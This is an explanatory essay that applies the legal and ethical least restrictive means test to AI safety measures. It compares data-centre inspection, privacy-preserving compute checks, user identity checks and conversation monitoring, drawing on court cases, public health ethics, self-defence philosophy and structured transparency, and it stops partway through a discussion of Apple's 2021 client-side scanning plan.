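# The least restrictive means test applied to AI safety measures

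## What the test asks and where it comes from

The least restrictive means test is a rule for judging measures that pursue a legitimate goal but intrude on people's privacy, liberty, property or confidentiality. Under the rule, such a measure is unjustified if a less intrusive one would achieve the goal well enough. Judges in the United States and Canada apply versions of the rule to laws that limit constitutional rights, and ethicists apply another to quarantines, screening programmes and other public health measures. The test matters for artificial intelligence because some ways of preventing serious harm from AI would involve watching much of what people and companies do with computers.

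Suppose a government bans training AI systems above a certain size without permission, and wants to know whether anyone is breaking the rule. It could send inspectors into every data centre with the power to read everything that runs there, including customers' files, firms' research and private conversations with chatbots. Or it could accept from each owner a mathematical proof that none of the jobs run in the data centre was a forbidden training run, and learn nothing else. If the proof would expose violators as reliably as the inspectors, a government that sends inspectors anyway fails the least restrictive means test. It is much harder to determine whether anyone can produce such a proof and how reliable it would need to be.

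A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, called weights, and much less on hand-written rules. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model or train it further without asking its developer. Training and inference both use compute, or processing power, which engineers often count in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). A workload is one job on the chips, such as a training run or a batch of user requests. The operator runs the chips, and the verifier is an outsider who checks the operator's claims about them. Pervasive monitoring means that inspectors continuously read the content of everyone's workloads, whether or not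 they suspect any wrongdoing.

### The three steps, and how they differ from proportionality

Someone applying the test works through three steps:

1. State the goal and check that it is legitimate.
2. List the available measures that would achieve it.
3. Compare how far each measure intrudes on people, and choose the one that intrudes least.

The result of the test depends heavily on how the government words its goal in the first step. If the goal is "knowing what runs in data centres", only reading everything will achieve it, so there is no less restrictive alternative to compare. If the goal is "preventing unlicensed training runs above a certain size", other measures might also achieve it. The narrower wording is also more honest, because nobody wants to read unrelated data, such as a hospital's billing records, for its own sake.

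The second step should compare the restriction with its alternatives, not with the rules already in force. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), Justice Anthony Kennedy objected that any restriction on speech could pass if it only had to add something to the existing rules. Inspectors who read everything in a data centre would surely find some violations that nobody finds today, but that is no evidence that they would find more than a proof would.

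Proportionality is the separate question of whether the goal justifies the burden a measure imposes. A measure can pass either test and fail the other. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, compare two policies for people with tuberculosis, one that offers them incentives to finish their treatment and one that detains them until they have finished it. Preventing an outbreak might well justify the burden of detention, but detention still fails the least restrictive means test if incentives would work. If a city wanted to end jaywalking completely, and only a camera on every corner would achieve this, the cameras would pass the least restrictive means test, but most people would still say that the goal does not justify them. Likewise, a proof that no forbidden training took place could be the least restrictive way to enforce a limit on training even if the limit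 itself were a bad idea.

### Three sources

American judges were striking down laws for excessive breadth by the 1930s, when the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a Georgia town's ban on handing out any literature without a licence. The clearest early statement of the principle came in *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960). An Arkansas law of 1958 required every teacher in a state-supported school or college to list under oath each year every organisation they had belonged to or regularly contributed to in the previous five years. B. T. Shelton, who had taught in Little Rock for twenty-five years, refused and lost his job. He was a member of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the civil rights organisation. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the law was part of a package against racial integration, and its segregationist sponsors openly intended it to drive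 NAACP members out of the schools.

The Court did not rest its decision on that motive. It accepted that a state may look into the fitness of its teachers, and that some of their associations could be relevant, but it struck down the law for being too broad. Teachers had to reveal their church, their party and every club, most of which could have no bearing on the classroom, to the people who decided each year whether to renew their contracts. The justices reasoned that even if no list became public, teachers would feel constant pressure to avoid ties that might displease their employers. Justice Potter Stewart's opinion mentioned narrower inquiries that Arkansas had not tried: asking some teachers about all their ties, asking all teachers about some of their ties, or asking only how many organisations a teacher belonged to and how much time they took up. The Court did not rule on whether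 those questions would be lawful, or check how well they would have served the state. It held that judges must view the breadth of a law in the light of "less drastic means for achieving the same basic purpose".

That idea now forms part of strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard by which American courts review laws. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to that interest, and is the least restrictive means of advancing it. The standard applies to laws that restrict protected speech because of its content, among others. Even in *Shelton*, the Court noted that it had allowed officials more leeway for the sake of efficiency when other kinds of interest were at stake.

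Canadian judges derived a similar rule from Section 1 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which permits limits on rights that the government can demonstrably justify in a free and democratic society. In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada turned that phrase into four requirements (Centre for Constitutional Studies, 2019). The government must show that its objective is important enough to override a right, that its means are rational, that they impair the right as little as possible, and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The third requirement, "minimal impairment", is the least restrictive means test. The fourth is proportionality in the sense used here, though Canadian lawyers use that word for the last three requirements together. In a 1988 case, judges applied minimal impairment to a Quebec law that required shop signs to be in French only, in order to protect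 the language. They accepted the aim but rejected the law, because Quebec could have allowed smaller English lettering beside the French.

Later in 1986, in *R. v. Edwards Books*, the Canadian court softened its wording, giving legislatures what Simon Fraser University describes as a reasonable margin in place of a precise line. The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg also doubted that the fourth step adds much, because a law that passes the others will almost always pass it too. He may be right about how judges decide, but the fourth step is still a separate question from whether a law uses the least intrusive means, because even the smallest intrusion that will achieve an important goal can be severe.

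The third source is ethics. Childress and colleagues proposed five conditions that a public health measure should meet before it overrides values such as liberty or privacy:

- effectiveness: the measure will probably protect public health;
- proportionality: the probable benefits outweigh the values that it infringes;
- necessity: no less troubling strategy would realise the goal;
- least infringement: officials keep the intrusion of the chosen measure to a minimum;
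- public justification: officials explain the measure to the people whom it affects.

They note that some of these come close to strict scrutiny, though their version is a moral requirement and strict scrutiny is a legal limit on American legislatures. Their version also covers more than liberty. When a measure affects confidentiality, officials should disclose only the kind and amount of information necessary for the goal, and only to those who need it. In disease screening, selective programmes are preferable to universal ones, and voluntary programmes to mandatory ones, provided that the milder programme would still achieve the goal. On this basis the group found mandatory screening of donated blood and organs easy to justify, and universal screening of the population for HIV impossible to justify, whether voluntary or mandatory.

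Listing both "necessity" and "least infringement" has caused some confusion. In *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, Allen and Selgelid (2017) argue that the two are logically equivalent, since if no less infringing measure can achieve the goal, the chosen measure is already the least infringing one. They reject the possible objection that necessity determines the kind of measure (a tax rather than a ban, say) while least infringement determines its degree. Kind and degree can't be cleanly separated, they argue, because a tax of a million per cent on sugary drinks is effectively a ban. They seem to be right, so the three-step version above makes a single comparison between particular measures described in full.

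### A worked example: minors and online pornography

Twice in about twenty years, the US Supreme Court has decided how far the law may burden adults to keep children away from online pornography. Challengers proposed much the same alternative both times.

The law at issue in *Ashcroft* was the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, which made it a crime to post material "harmful to minors" on the web for commercial purposes. The penalty was a fine of $50,000 and up to six months in prison. Site owners had a defence if they screened visitors by credit card or other proof of age. The challengers, who included web publishers, proposed filtering software on home computers instead. The U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to leave in place an order that blocked the law while the case went on.

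The majority first compared how intrusive the two measures were. A filter acts at the receiving end, so adults without children can read what they like without identifying themselves, parents can switch the filter off, and no publisher has to fear prosecution. The majority then compared effectiveness, where the evidence also favoured filters. One witness had estimated that 40 per cent of the harmful material came from abroad, beyond the practical reach of the Act. Domestic publishers could move overseas, and some minors had their own credit cards. Filters could also cover email, which the Act did not. An expert commission that Congress had set up scored filters 7.4 for effectiveness on servers and 6.5 on home computers, against 5.9 for adult identification systems and 5.5 for credit card checks.

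The government argued that filters were not a real alternative, because Congress could not order parents to install them. Kennedy replied that Congress could encourage their use, for instance through schools and libraries. A measure can therefore count as an alternative at the second step even if the state can only promote it. The ruling was provisional, however. The findings of fact were five years old, and nobody had measured how often filters blocked too much or too little. The Court sent the case back for a trial where the government could still try to prove that filters were less effective.

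The U.S. Supreme Court case *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a 2023 Texas law. The law requires commercial websites to check that visitors are adults, using government identification or transaction records, if more than a third of the site's content is sexual and harmful to minors. Sites that don't comply face penalties of up to $10,000 a day. At least 21 other states had similar laws. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny, concluded that filters would be less restrictive, and blocked the law. The Supreme Court upheld it 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had joined the majority in *Ashcroft*, wrote the opinion.

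Thomas applied a weaker standard, intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. He reasoned that states may keep this material from children, that this power includes the power to require proof of age, and that any burden on adults is therefore incidental. The 1998 Act was different because a publisher who checked every visitor's age could still face charges and have to prove the defence in court. Under the weaker standard, Thomas was willing to assume that filters were at least as effective and still uphold the law. He also left open whether Texas allowed face scans, which the challengers considered better for privacy, because the state had no duty to choose the least restrictive method. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*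 describes this as a less stringent test than that of 2004 and a possible shift in the Court's free-speech cases.

Thomas and Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, disagreed largely about how strict scrutiny affects a government that has a good reason to act. Thomas held that strict scrutiny works only if almost no law survives it, which makes it the wrong test for a practice as widely accepted as checking someone's age. Kagan thought that a careful state could pass. If filters were less effective than age checks, judges would set filters aside and ask only whether another equally effective way of checking age would burden adults less. She argued that this question matters because a visitor who uploads a driving licence to a pornography site has no control over who may later buy, hack or subpoena the record. Her account is closer to the three-step test, which never requires a government to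 give up its goal, only a needlessly intrusive way of reaching it. But Thomas's worry is reasonable, because judges who can always imagine a milder measure may end up rejecting every measure.

American courts had dropped the least restrictive means requirement in other areas long before. In 1982 campus police arrested a saleswoman who was demonstrating housewares in a dormitory of the State University of New York, which barred private businesses from its premises. Students sued, and an appeals court asked whether the ban was the least restrictive means of serving the university's aims. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989) the U.S. Supreme Court called that an error. It required only a reasonable "fit" between the government's ends and its means for restrictions on commercial speech, which American law protects less than political or artistic speech. The same holds for rules on the time, place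 and manner of speech, even political speech. Whether US law requires an official to look for the least restrictive measure therefore depends on what the measure burdens and how directly. An American court might never apply the strict test to a rule that opened a cloud company's business records to inspectors. The version that Childress and colleagues gave has no such threshold, so a legislator can use it even in cases where a court would not.

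### The safety goals

When the test is applied to AI, the first step requires a more specific goal than "safety", and three matter here. One is limiting dangerous training, which means keeping anyone from building a model that is too hazardous to exist, or a powerful one without agreed safeguards. Another is stopping misuse by users, such as asking a finished model for help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. The last is checking developers' claims, for example that a company tested a model before releasing it, or that the model the public now uses is the one it tested.

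These goals require different information. To enforce a limit on training, a verifier may need to know only the size and type of each workload. To stop misuse, someone has to learn something about what users ask or who they are. To check a developer's claim, a verifier needs a reliable link between the claim and what the computers did. The least restrictive measure for one goal can be useless for another. For example, a proof that a data centre hosted no large training run does not show whether a user is asking how to culture a pathogen.

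A government with all three goals will need several measures at once. Allen and Selgelid point out that a rule of "only the least infringing measure" makes sense when officials will use a single measure for a single goal. If officials applied the rule mechanically to several measures, it could forbid a second mild measure that would do further good, merely because the first was milder. It is more sensible to compare whole packages of measures and check whether another package would protect people as well while intruding on them less.

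## How effective the less intrusive measure must be

A milder measure rarely works exactly as well as the one it would replace. Anyone who applies the least restrictive means test therefore has to decide how much effectiveness, if any, to give up to spare people an intrusion. Judges and philosophers give three main answers, which can lead to opposite verdicts on the same two measures.

### Three readings of the test

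Suppose a government can enforce its limit on training in one of two ways. With full inspection, officials read everything that runs in every data centre and catch 97% of forbidden training runs. With a privacy-preserving check, they learn only the size and type of each workload and catch 95%. (These percentages are only illustrative.)

On the strict reading, a milder measure counts as an alternative only if it works at least as well as the one it would replace. The check falls two points short, so the government may inspect. Kagan applied the strict reading in her dissent in the Texas case, and it is also a common starting point in the ethics of war. Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) describes a rule against harm in war where less harmful means could have achieved "the same benefits".

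On the threshold reading, a milder measure counts if it works well enough, even if something else works better. If 90% detection is enough, both measures qualify, and the government must use the check because it intrudes less. If the threshold is 96%, only inspection qualifies. The threshold can also be set relative to how well the more intrusive measure works. The ethicist Nancy Kass, whose framework Allen and Selgelid discuss, says officials should choose the option that poses fewer risks to liberty and privacy as long as it does not significantly reduce the benefits. Legal wording often leaves the choice of reading open. For example, *When "less restrictive means" are more restrictive of other interests*, from The Volokh Conspiracy, defines a necessary action as one with no other "comparatively effective" way to the same end, which could mean equally effective or only roughly so.

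On the trade-off reading, officials weigh the effectiveness they would lose against the intrusion they would avoid. To do this, they need to know how many more runs would go undetected and how much damage those runs would do, as well as the two percentages. A drop from 97% to 95% is only two percentage points, but it raises the number of undetected runs by two thirds, from three in every hundred attempts to five. If companies attempt fifty forbidden runs a year, the check misses one more each year than inspection would, compared with one more every five hundred years if there is only one attempt every ten years.

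On the trade-off reading, inspection passes only if 0.02 × *N* × *H* is at least as large as *I*, where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *H* is the expected harm from each undetected run, and *I* is the extra intrusion of a year of full inspection, with *H* and *I* in the same moral units. All three are hard to estimate, and *H* is especially contentious because some people think an undetected run could end in human extinction. But anyone who prefers one measure to the other on this reading is implicitly putting a value on the two percentage points.

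### Lazar's defender

Philosophers have met the same problem in self-defence, where they generally agree that a defender may use only the force necessary to avert the threat. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, first defines harm as necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by inflicting less harm on the attacker. A defender who could save his life by breaking the attacker's leg may not kill her. Lazar then widens the definition to include harm to bystanders, and gives each harm a moral weight, because an attacker's interests count for less than a bystander's.

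The next correction, which Lazar proposes, is to judge necessity by what a reasonable person would conclude from the evidence available to the defender. Suppose a defender shoots an attacker dead when a hidden button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. If he had no way of knowing about the button, it seems wrong to call the shooting unnecessary. Lazar points out that if facts nobody could have known counted, lethal defence would almost never be necessary, because a shot at just the right place and angle would nearly always disable an attacker without killing her. This standard can also count against a defender. Someone who throws a grenade at an attacker standing beside a bystander, when a single shot would have done, acts unnecessarily even if the bystander escapes by luck. By the same reasoning, a government that inspects data centres today does not fail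 the test just because a mathematician will invent a better check in ten years. It might fail if someone had already published a better check and officials had not looked for it.

Even with these corrections, the definition assumes that every option either averts the threat or doesn't. In Lazar's main example, a defender can disarm his attacker, breaking her rib, which gives him a 0.5 chance of surviving, or shoot her dead, which gives him a 0.9 chance. Both options can avert the threat and disarming does less harm, so the definition requires him to disarm her. It would require this even if disarming had only a 0.1 chance of success. That can't be right, because it gives no weight to the defender's life.

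An obvious fix is to require the defender to choose the least harmful option among those whose chance of success meets some threshold. Lazar doubts that anyone can set the threshold without being arbitrary, so he tries deriving it from proportionality. The defender may then seek the best chance of survival that does not involve disproportionate harm, and necessity rules out an option only if a less harmful one offers an equal or better chance. This amounts to the strict reading with a proportionality check applied first. Killing someone who is trying to kill you is probably proportionate, so the defender may shoot.

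But suppose that disarming the attacker has a 0.85 chance of success. Under the "equal or better" test, the defender may still kill her instead of breaking her rib, because killing her raises the chance of success by 0.05. Lazar finds it implausible that an attacker's life could count for so little. Changing the wording to "similar or better", which is inspired by the law of armed conflict, doesn't help. Someone would have to define "similar", and the same kind of counterexample would reappear on either side of the new threshold.

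Lazar concludes that, to judge necessity, options have to be compared on protection and harm together. On his final definition, a defensive harm is necessary if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge that, compared with each less harmful alternative, its extra protection for the victims justifies its extra risk of morally weighted harm. In the original example, the defender has to ask whether a 0.4 greater chance of saving his life justifies killing the attacker rather than breaking her rib. If disarming her has a 0.85 chance of saving him, he has to ask whether a 0.05 greater chance justifies killing her.

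Lazar illustrates the definition with pairs of numbers, for harm inflicted and harm averted. If one option scores [10, 10] and another [11, 10], the second option inflicts an extra unit of harm for nothing and would fail any version of the test. If the options score [10, 10] and [15, 14], the second option inflicts five more units of harm to avert four more, so one unit is superfluous. The strict reading would allow this option because it is more effective, but Lazar's definition rules it out.

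Under Lazar's definition, a disproportionate measure normally fails the necessity test too. Doing nothing is usually one of the alternatives, and a measure whose total benefit does not justify its total burden is worse than doing nothing. The cameras that would end jaywalking, for example, pass the test on the strict reading but fail it on Lazar's, because the city is better off without them. Lazar notes an exception for cases in which every available option, including doing nothing, does disproportionate harm.

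### What the last two points buy

Jeff McMahan reached a similar conclusion independently of Lazar. In *The Limits of Self-Defense* (2016), he distinguishes a traditional interpretation of necessity from a trade-off interpretation. Under the traditional interpretation, which corresponds to the strict reading, a defensive act is unnecessary only if some alternative would cause less harm and be at least as likely to succeed. Under the trade-off interpretation, the necessary act is the one with the morally best balance between harm prevented and harm caused.

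In one of McMahan's counterexamples to the traditional view, ten people are culpably trying to kill a hundred innocent people. A rescuer can kill all ten, with a 99% chance of saving the hundred, or kill just one of them, which is certain to save the hundred but would also kill two innocent bystanders. The traditional interpretation favours the second option because it is more likely to succeed and causes fewer deaths. McMahan thinks the rescuer must accept the 1% risk and spare the bystanders, and that a necessity condition which forbids this is perverse. He had earlier treated the trade-off as an additional principle alongside traditional necessity, but came to regard that as a mistake.

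He also suggests taking the less harmful option as given and asking whether the greater harm would be a proportionate way to avoid whatever that option leaves unprevented. If a victim can stop a would-be murderer without harming him but would suffer a painful bruise, killing him instead would only spare her the bruise, which can't justify a death. If the milder option would leave her with two broken legs, killing him might be justified.

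In the data-centre example, officials would have to suppose that the privacy-preserving check is already in place, then ask whether reading everyone's data would be a proportionate way to catch two more forbidden runs in every hundred. They could not defend inspection by citing its 97% detection rate, because the check would already catch 95%. This seems to be the most useful way to apply the trade-off reading, since officials must say what the additional intrusion would achieve. The method is harder to apply to more than two options. McMahan concedes that option A may be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, so a series of paired comparisons could eliminate the best option. He thinks that other methods may face the same difficulty.

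Self-defence differs from AI regulation in two ways that affect the weighing. First, an attacker has usually done something to forfeit protection, but almost none of the people whose data an inspector would see have done so. They resemble McMahan's bystanders, so their privacy should count in full, although an inspector who reads their files does not kill them. The second difference is whose safety is at risk. Lazar's definition can leave more than one option open, and a defender who is reluctant to do harm may choose a milder, less effective one at his own risk. McMahan suspects that a third party with a duty to protect a victim may not let her suffer broken legs out of mercy to her attacker, though he leaves the question open. A government is in the third party's position, so it might owe its citizens full inspection if the two points really were worth the intrusion. That obligation would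 come from its duty to protect them, since the least restrictive means test can only forbid measures.

### When effectiveness differs or measures combine

A measure can pass the strict reading merely because there was nothing equally effective to compare it with. Allen and Selgelid make this point about the necessity condition that Childress and colleagues proposed for public health. The condition applies only when "all other things" are equal, including effectiveness, so it gives no guidance on choosing between two measures when one is both more effective and more intrusive.

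Their example compares an education campaign that produces 10 units of benefit at a cost of 1 with a quarantine that produces 20 at a cost of 10. Education has a far better ratio of benefit to cost but achieves only half as much, so the condition cannot rank the two. Lazar's method can rank them if the units are comparable. Quarantine adds 10 units of benefit for 9 of cost, so the extra intrusion is just worth it. The trade-off reading therefore does not always favour the milder measure or the one with the better ratio.

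Allen and Selgelid separate the costs that a measure imposes from the benefits people forgo when officials choose something weaker. The strict condition counts only the costs of the measure, because people forgo no benefits when officials switch between equally effective measures. But officials often do not know whether two measures are equally effective. In a dispute over banning trans fats in food, one ethicist argued that education and labelling might work as well as a ban. Two others replied that people would probably die while everyone waited to find out. Allen and Selgelid suggest grading how well a measure meets each condition, so that meeting one condition well can make up for meeting another less well, and officials can take account of how confident they are. Their suggestion, which they only sketch, comes close to the trade-off reading.

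When officials can combine measures, Allen and Selgelid would use the condition only to compare measures with the same narrow aim. Quarantine slows the spread of a disease and medicine helps people who already have it, so officials may use both.

For data centres, combining mild checks can change the result of the strict reading even when the aim is the same. Suppose that a second mild check, perhaps an outside measurement of electricity use, catches half of the forbidden runs that the privacy-preserving check misses. Together the two catch 97.5%, which is better than full inspection. The government may then no longer inspect, provided that the two checks together still intrude less. But it would need good evidence that the second check catches half of the missed runs. A company that has found a way to disguise a run from one check may have disguised it from the other as well, in which case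 the second adds little.

### Blackmun's complaint and the Canadian reply

People have long worried that judges can always imagine a milder measure. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois State Board of Elections v. Socialist Workers Party* (1979) concerned the number of signatures that new parties and independent candidates needed to get on the ballot. Illinois required 25,000 for statewide elections and 5% of the votes cast in the previous election for local ones, which for a new party in Chicago's 1977 mayoral election initially came to 63,373. The Court held that states must adopt the least drastic means of achieving their ends, and struck down the higher requirement because Illinois could not plausibly claim that it needed more signatures in one city than in the whole state.

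Justice Harry Blackmun joined the majority but wrote separately to object to the phrase "least drastic means". He thought that any judge who wasn't very unimaginative could come up with something slightly less drastic in almost any situation, and could then use it to strike down any law. His objection is weak in the Illinois case itself, because the state had already adopted the milder rule for larger elections and so had shown what it considered enough. It is stronger when a judge chooses the standard after seeing the measures. A judge who disliked inspection could declare 90% detection sufficient, and one who liked it could insist on 96%. The strict reading limits this freedom, because an imagined alternative must also work at least as well. But it also lets the government disqualify every alternative that catches fewer than 97% of forbidden runs by defining its goal as catching 97%.

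Canadian judges have tried to prevent that trick. In 2003 Alberta began requiring a photograph on every driver's licence to combat identity theft, ending an exemption for religious objectors. The Hutterian Brethren, a rural religious community whose members believe that the Bible forbids them to be photographed, challenged the rule and proposed licences without photographs, marked as not valid for identification. A trial judge found that the rule failed the minimal impairment test and restored the exemption.

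The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), was divided on the result but did not adopt the strict reading. The majority held that an alternative need not achieve the government's goal to the same extent, as long as it achieves it in a real and substantial way. It also said judges should not accept a goal worded so exactingly that no other measure could meet it. This is a threshold reading. It also answers Blackmun, because a milder measure that substantially defeats the goal does not count. The Hutterites lost because the majority thought any exemption would significantly compromise a system that relied on a database containing every licence holder's photograph.

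The dissenting judge, Rosalie Abella, considered how much difference an exemption would make. More than 700,000 Albertans had no driver's licence and so were already missing from the database. She saw no evidence that adding about 250 Hutterites to it would make a noticeable difference to identity theft. Her argument seems better than the majority's. The majority asked whether an exemption would leave a gap, but it was more important to ask how much that gap would weaken a system that already had a far larger one.

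The majority did weigh benefits against burdens, but at the final step of the Canadian test, where the weighing is no easier to do well. Ginn (2015), in a comment also titled *Alberta v Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony*, observes that the Court significantly emphasized this step, which judges had largely ignored until then, and that it arguably played down the harm to the people affected.

For AI, legislators could do much of this weighing before any dispute arises. A law might require officials to use the least intrusive check that catches at least 95% of training runs above the limit. Judges could not change the threshold to suit a particular case, and engineers would know what they had to build. Legislators would have to justify the 95% threshold by explaining why catching the remaining runs was not worth the additional intrusion.

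## How to tell which measure is less intrusive

A law that requires the least intrusive check with a 95% detection rate sets how effective a check must be. Officials still have to decide which qualifying check intrudes least, and the answer often isn't obvious because measures burden people in different ways.

Allen and Selgelid compare two policies on sugary drinks to show why it can be hard to tell which measure is less intrusive. One is a nationwide ban on drinks over half a litre, and the other is a 20% tax on the same drinks only in the poorest areas, where (in their example) obesity is more common. Suppose the two prevent equal amounts of obesity. The tax restricts liberty less, since people can still buy the drinks. But it falls entirely on poor areas, while the ban applies to everyone equally, so the ban may be less intrusive once fairness counts. Allen and Selgelid treat losses of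 liberty, privacy and justice as separate burdens, and they fault the ethicist in the trans fats dispute for counting only liberty.

### Five questions about watching

Most differences between ways of monitoring people come down to five questions:

- Whom do the watchers watch: everyone, or only people they have reason to suspect?
- What do they see: whole conversations, a name, or a single number?
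- Who are they: a few named inspectors, a company's staff, the police, or the public?
- What may they do with what they see: enforce one rule, or anything they like?
- Can the people they watch check up on them?

It is easy to forget that two measures can expose the same text and still differ in how intrusive they are. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. A safety reviewer checking for plans to make a biological weapon might read the same prompts. The two kinds of reading differ in what the readers may do with the text, and perhaps in whether users can find out about the reading.

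On a rough judgement, typical versions of four measures compare like this:

| Measure | Who is under watch | What the watchers see | Who they are | What they may do with it | Can people check up on them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading all chatbot conversations | Severe: every user | Severe: everything users write | Moderate: company staff, perhaps police | Severe: many uses, hard to limit | Severe: users cannot tell who read what |
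| Identity checks for users | Severe: every user | Moderate: a name and a document | Moderate: the company or a contractor | Moderate: grant access, but records may leak | Moderate: users know of the check, not what happens to the record |
| Inspectors in data centres | Mild: a few firms, if customers' files stay closed | Severe: code, weights and business plans | Mild: a few named officials | Mild: enforce one rule | Mild: the firm's staff can accompany them |
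| Published totals | Severe: everyone whom the total counts | Mild: one number | Severe: the whole world | Severe: anything | Moderate: everyone sees the number, few can verify it |

If one measure is at least as mild as another on all five questions, and milder on at least one, it is usually safe to call it less intrusive. Identity checks pass that test against reading everyone's conversations. Even then there are exceptions. India's rules for large messaging services, which *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes, require the services to be able to tell the authorities who first sent a message, without disclosing its content. For a whistleblower whose message is already public, the name is the only secret left. (The same rules forbid such an order where less intrusive means would work, so India has written a version of the least restrictive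 means test into them.)

Adding up the scores does not reliably show which measure is less intrusive. Published totals, for example, rate "severe" on three questions, yet few people would mind them. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports one such figure. Anyone in the world can read it and use it for any purpose, which would be alarming for a conversation but hardly matters for a number. Who can see information matters only in proportion to how much it reveals. Rijo also notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for the figure, so it reveals little about the company either.

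### Millions of people or a few firms

Suppose a government could prevent the same misuse either by making 100 million chatbot users prove who they are, which takes each of them two minutes, or by sending inspectors into twenty AI companies for a month every year. The identity checks would take about 3.3 million hours in total. The inspections would probably take far less time, but they would open each company's most valuable work to outsiders. Inspection may well be less intrusive if officials add up the burdens, but the identity checks may be if officials compare the heaviest burden each measure puts on any one person or company.

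Neither method is enough alone. An average of two minutes does not show that people without a passport or driving licence lose access altogether. These people are likely to be poorer than most, like the people who pay the drinks tax. Companies can hire lawyers, raise prices or leave the business. These points favour inspection, as long as the inspectors see only the companies' own affairs.

Inspecting twenty companies may still mean watching millions of people. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by thedavidsj, compares AI chips with uranium. Inspectors can follow uranium to a power station without watching anyone who uses the electricity, but AI chips have countless uses, so strict control over them would intrude on everyone who relies on them. The writer, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to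 pick out only the dangerous uses and concluded that there was probably none. Others are still looking. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

European lawmakers face a similar choice over child abuse images. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reports that governments want to let internet services scan all their users voluntarily, while the European Parliament wants to make scanning compulsory but limit it to suspects. Childress and colleagues prefer voluntary programmes to mandatory ones, but here the companies volunteer and their users have no say. The Parliament's version is probably harsher on each suspect, but it leaves everyone else alone. The Parliament also wants a judge to approve each search, which the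 governments and the European Commission oppose, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). On the five questions, the Parliament's version seems clearly less intrusive, though it may also find fewer offenders.

### Personal privacy or trade secrets

Inspectors who stay out of customers' files would still see trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models, but personal privacy should usually weigh more than commercial secrecy. A company that loses a trade secret mostly loses money, and a court can order whoever leaked it to pay. Someone whose conversation about an illness or an affair becomes public may lose a job or a marriage, and money is a poor substitute for either.

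Model weights are an exception, because an inspector who leaked them could cause the harm that inspections are meant to prevent. Officials should treat that risk as making inspection less effective as well as more intrusive.

### Structured transparency

Some of these conflicts arise only because watchers learn more than they need. A doorman who checks a customer's age on a driving licence also sees the name and address. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call this the bundling problem. They also describe a copy problem, in which people lose control of information once someone else has a copy. A trusted overseer can help with both problems, but the overseer then knows more than anyone else, and somebody has to watch them.

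Their name for the alternative is structured transparency. A system has it to the extent that it enforces predetermined rules about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. A sniffer dog is a simple example, because it can show that a bag contains no bomb without revealing what the bag does contain. Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts, which they illustrate with a letter:

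- **Input privacy** means that people can process information without seeing it, as a postal service carries a sealed envelope. In AI, a program could screen users' requests for signs of weapons work inside a protected part of a computer, where the company's staff could not read them.
- **Output privacy** means that whoever receives a result cannot work backwards from it to the data. The writer of a letter achieves this by leaving out sensitive details. An AI company that publishes how many dangerous requests it refused could add a little random noise, so that nobody can tell whether a particular laboratory's requests are in the total.
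- **Input verification** means that the recipient can confirm where the information came from, as with a signature. AI chips could sign their own usage records, which would stop an operator from inventing them.
- **Output verification** means that the recipient can confirm that nobody interfered with the processing, as with an unbroken wax seal. An operator might report that none of its workloads exceeded a legal limit, and prove that the agreed program reached that result from the full set of signed records.
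- **Flow governance** means that everyone with a stake in the information has a guarantee that its use will not change without authority. The equivalent for a letter is a safe that only the recipient can open. For a program that screens AI users, a change to what it looks for might need digital signatures from the company, a regulator and a civil liberties group.

Privacy and verification tend to conflict, because the easiest way to check a claim is to look at the data behind it. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptography can ease the conflict, for example by letting an auditor run an agreed test on records the auditor never sees. But they admit the tools are "morally agnostic". A company could analyse its users' activity with perfect input and output privacy and still use the results to manipulate them.

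### Monitoring without readers

Critics of privacy-preserving monitoring argue that if a program compares everything people write with a list of forbidden things, those people are under surveillance even if no human reads any of it. They also object that somebody else decides what goes on the list.

Abelson, Anderson and twelve other computer security experts give the most thorough version of this argument in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), which examines client-side scanning on phones. In client-side scanning, a person's own device searches for forbidden material before encrypting it or after decrypting it. For photographs, the device calculates a short fingerprint of each image that survives resizing and other small changes, and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known images.

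In August 2021 Apple proposed a careful system for finding images of child sexual abuse. It would check only photos that users were backing up to iCloud, Apple's storage service, against a list of fingerprints of known images. A fingerprint could go on the list only if child-safety organisations in two separate jurisdictions supplied it. Apple would learn nothing about a user until about thirty images matched. It would then see low-resolution copies, run a second fingerprint test, and have an employee review the matches before reporting anyone. The plan might have reached more than a billion devices, but Apple would have seen nothing from nearly all of their owners.

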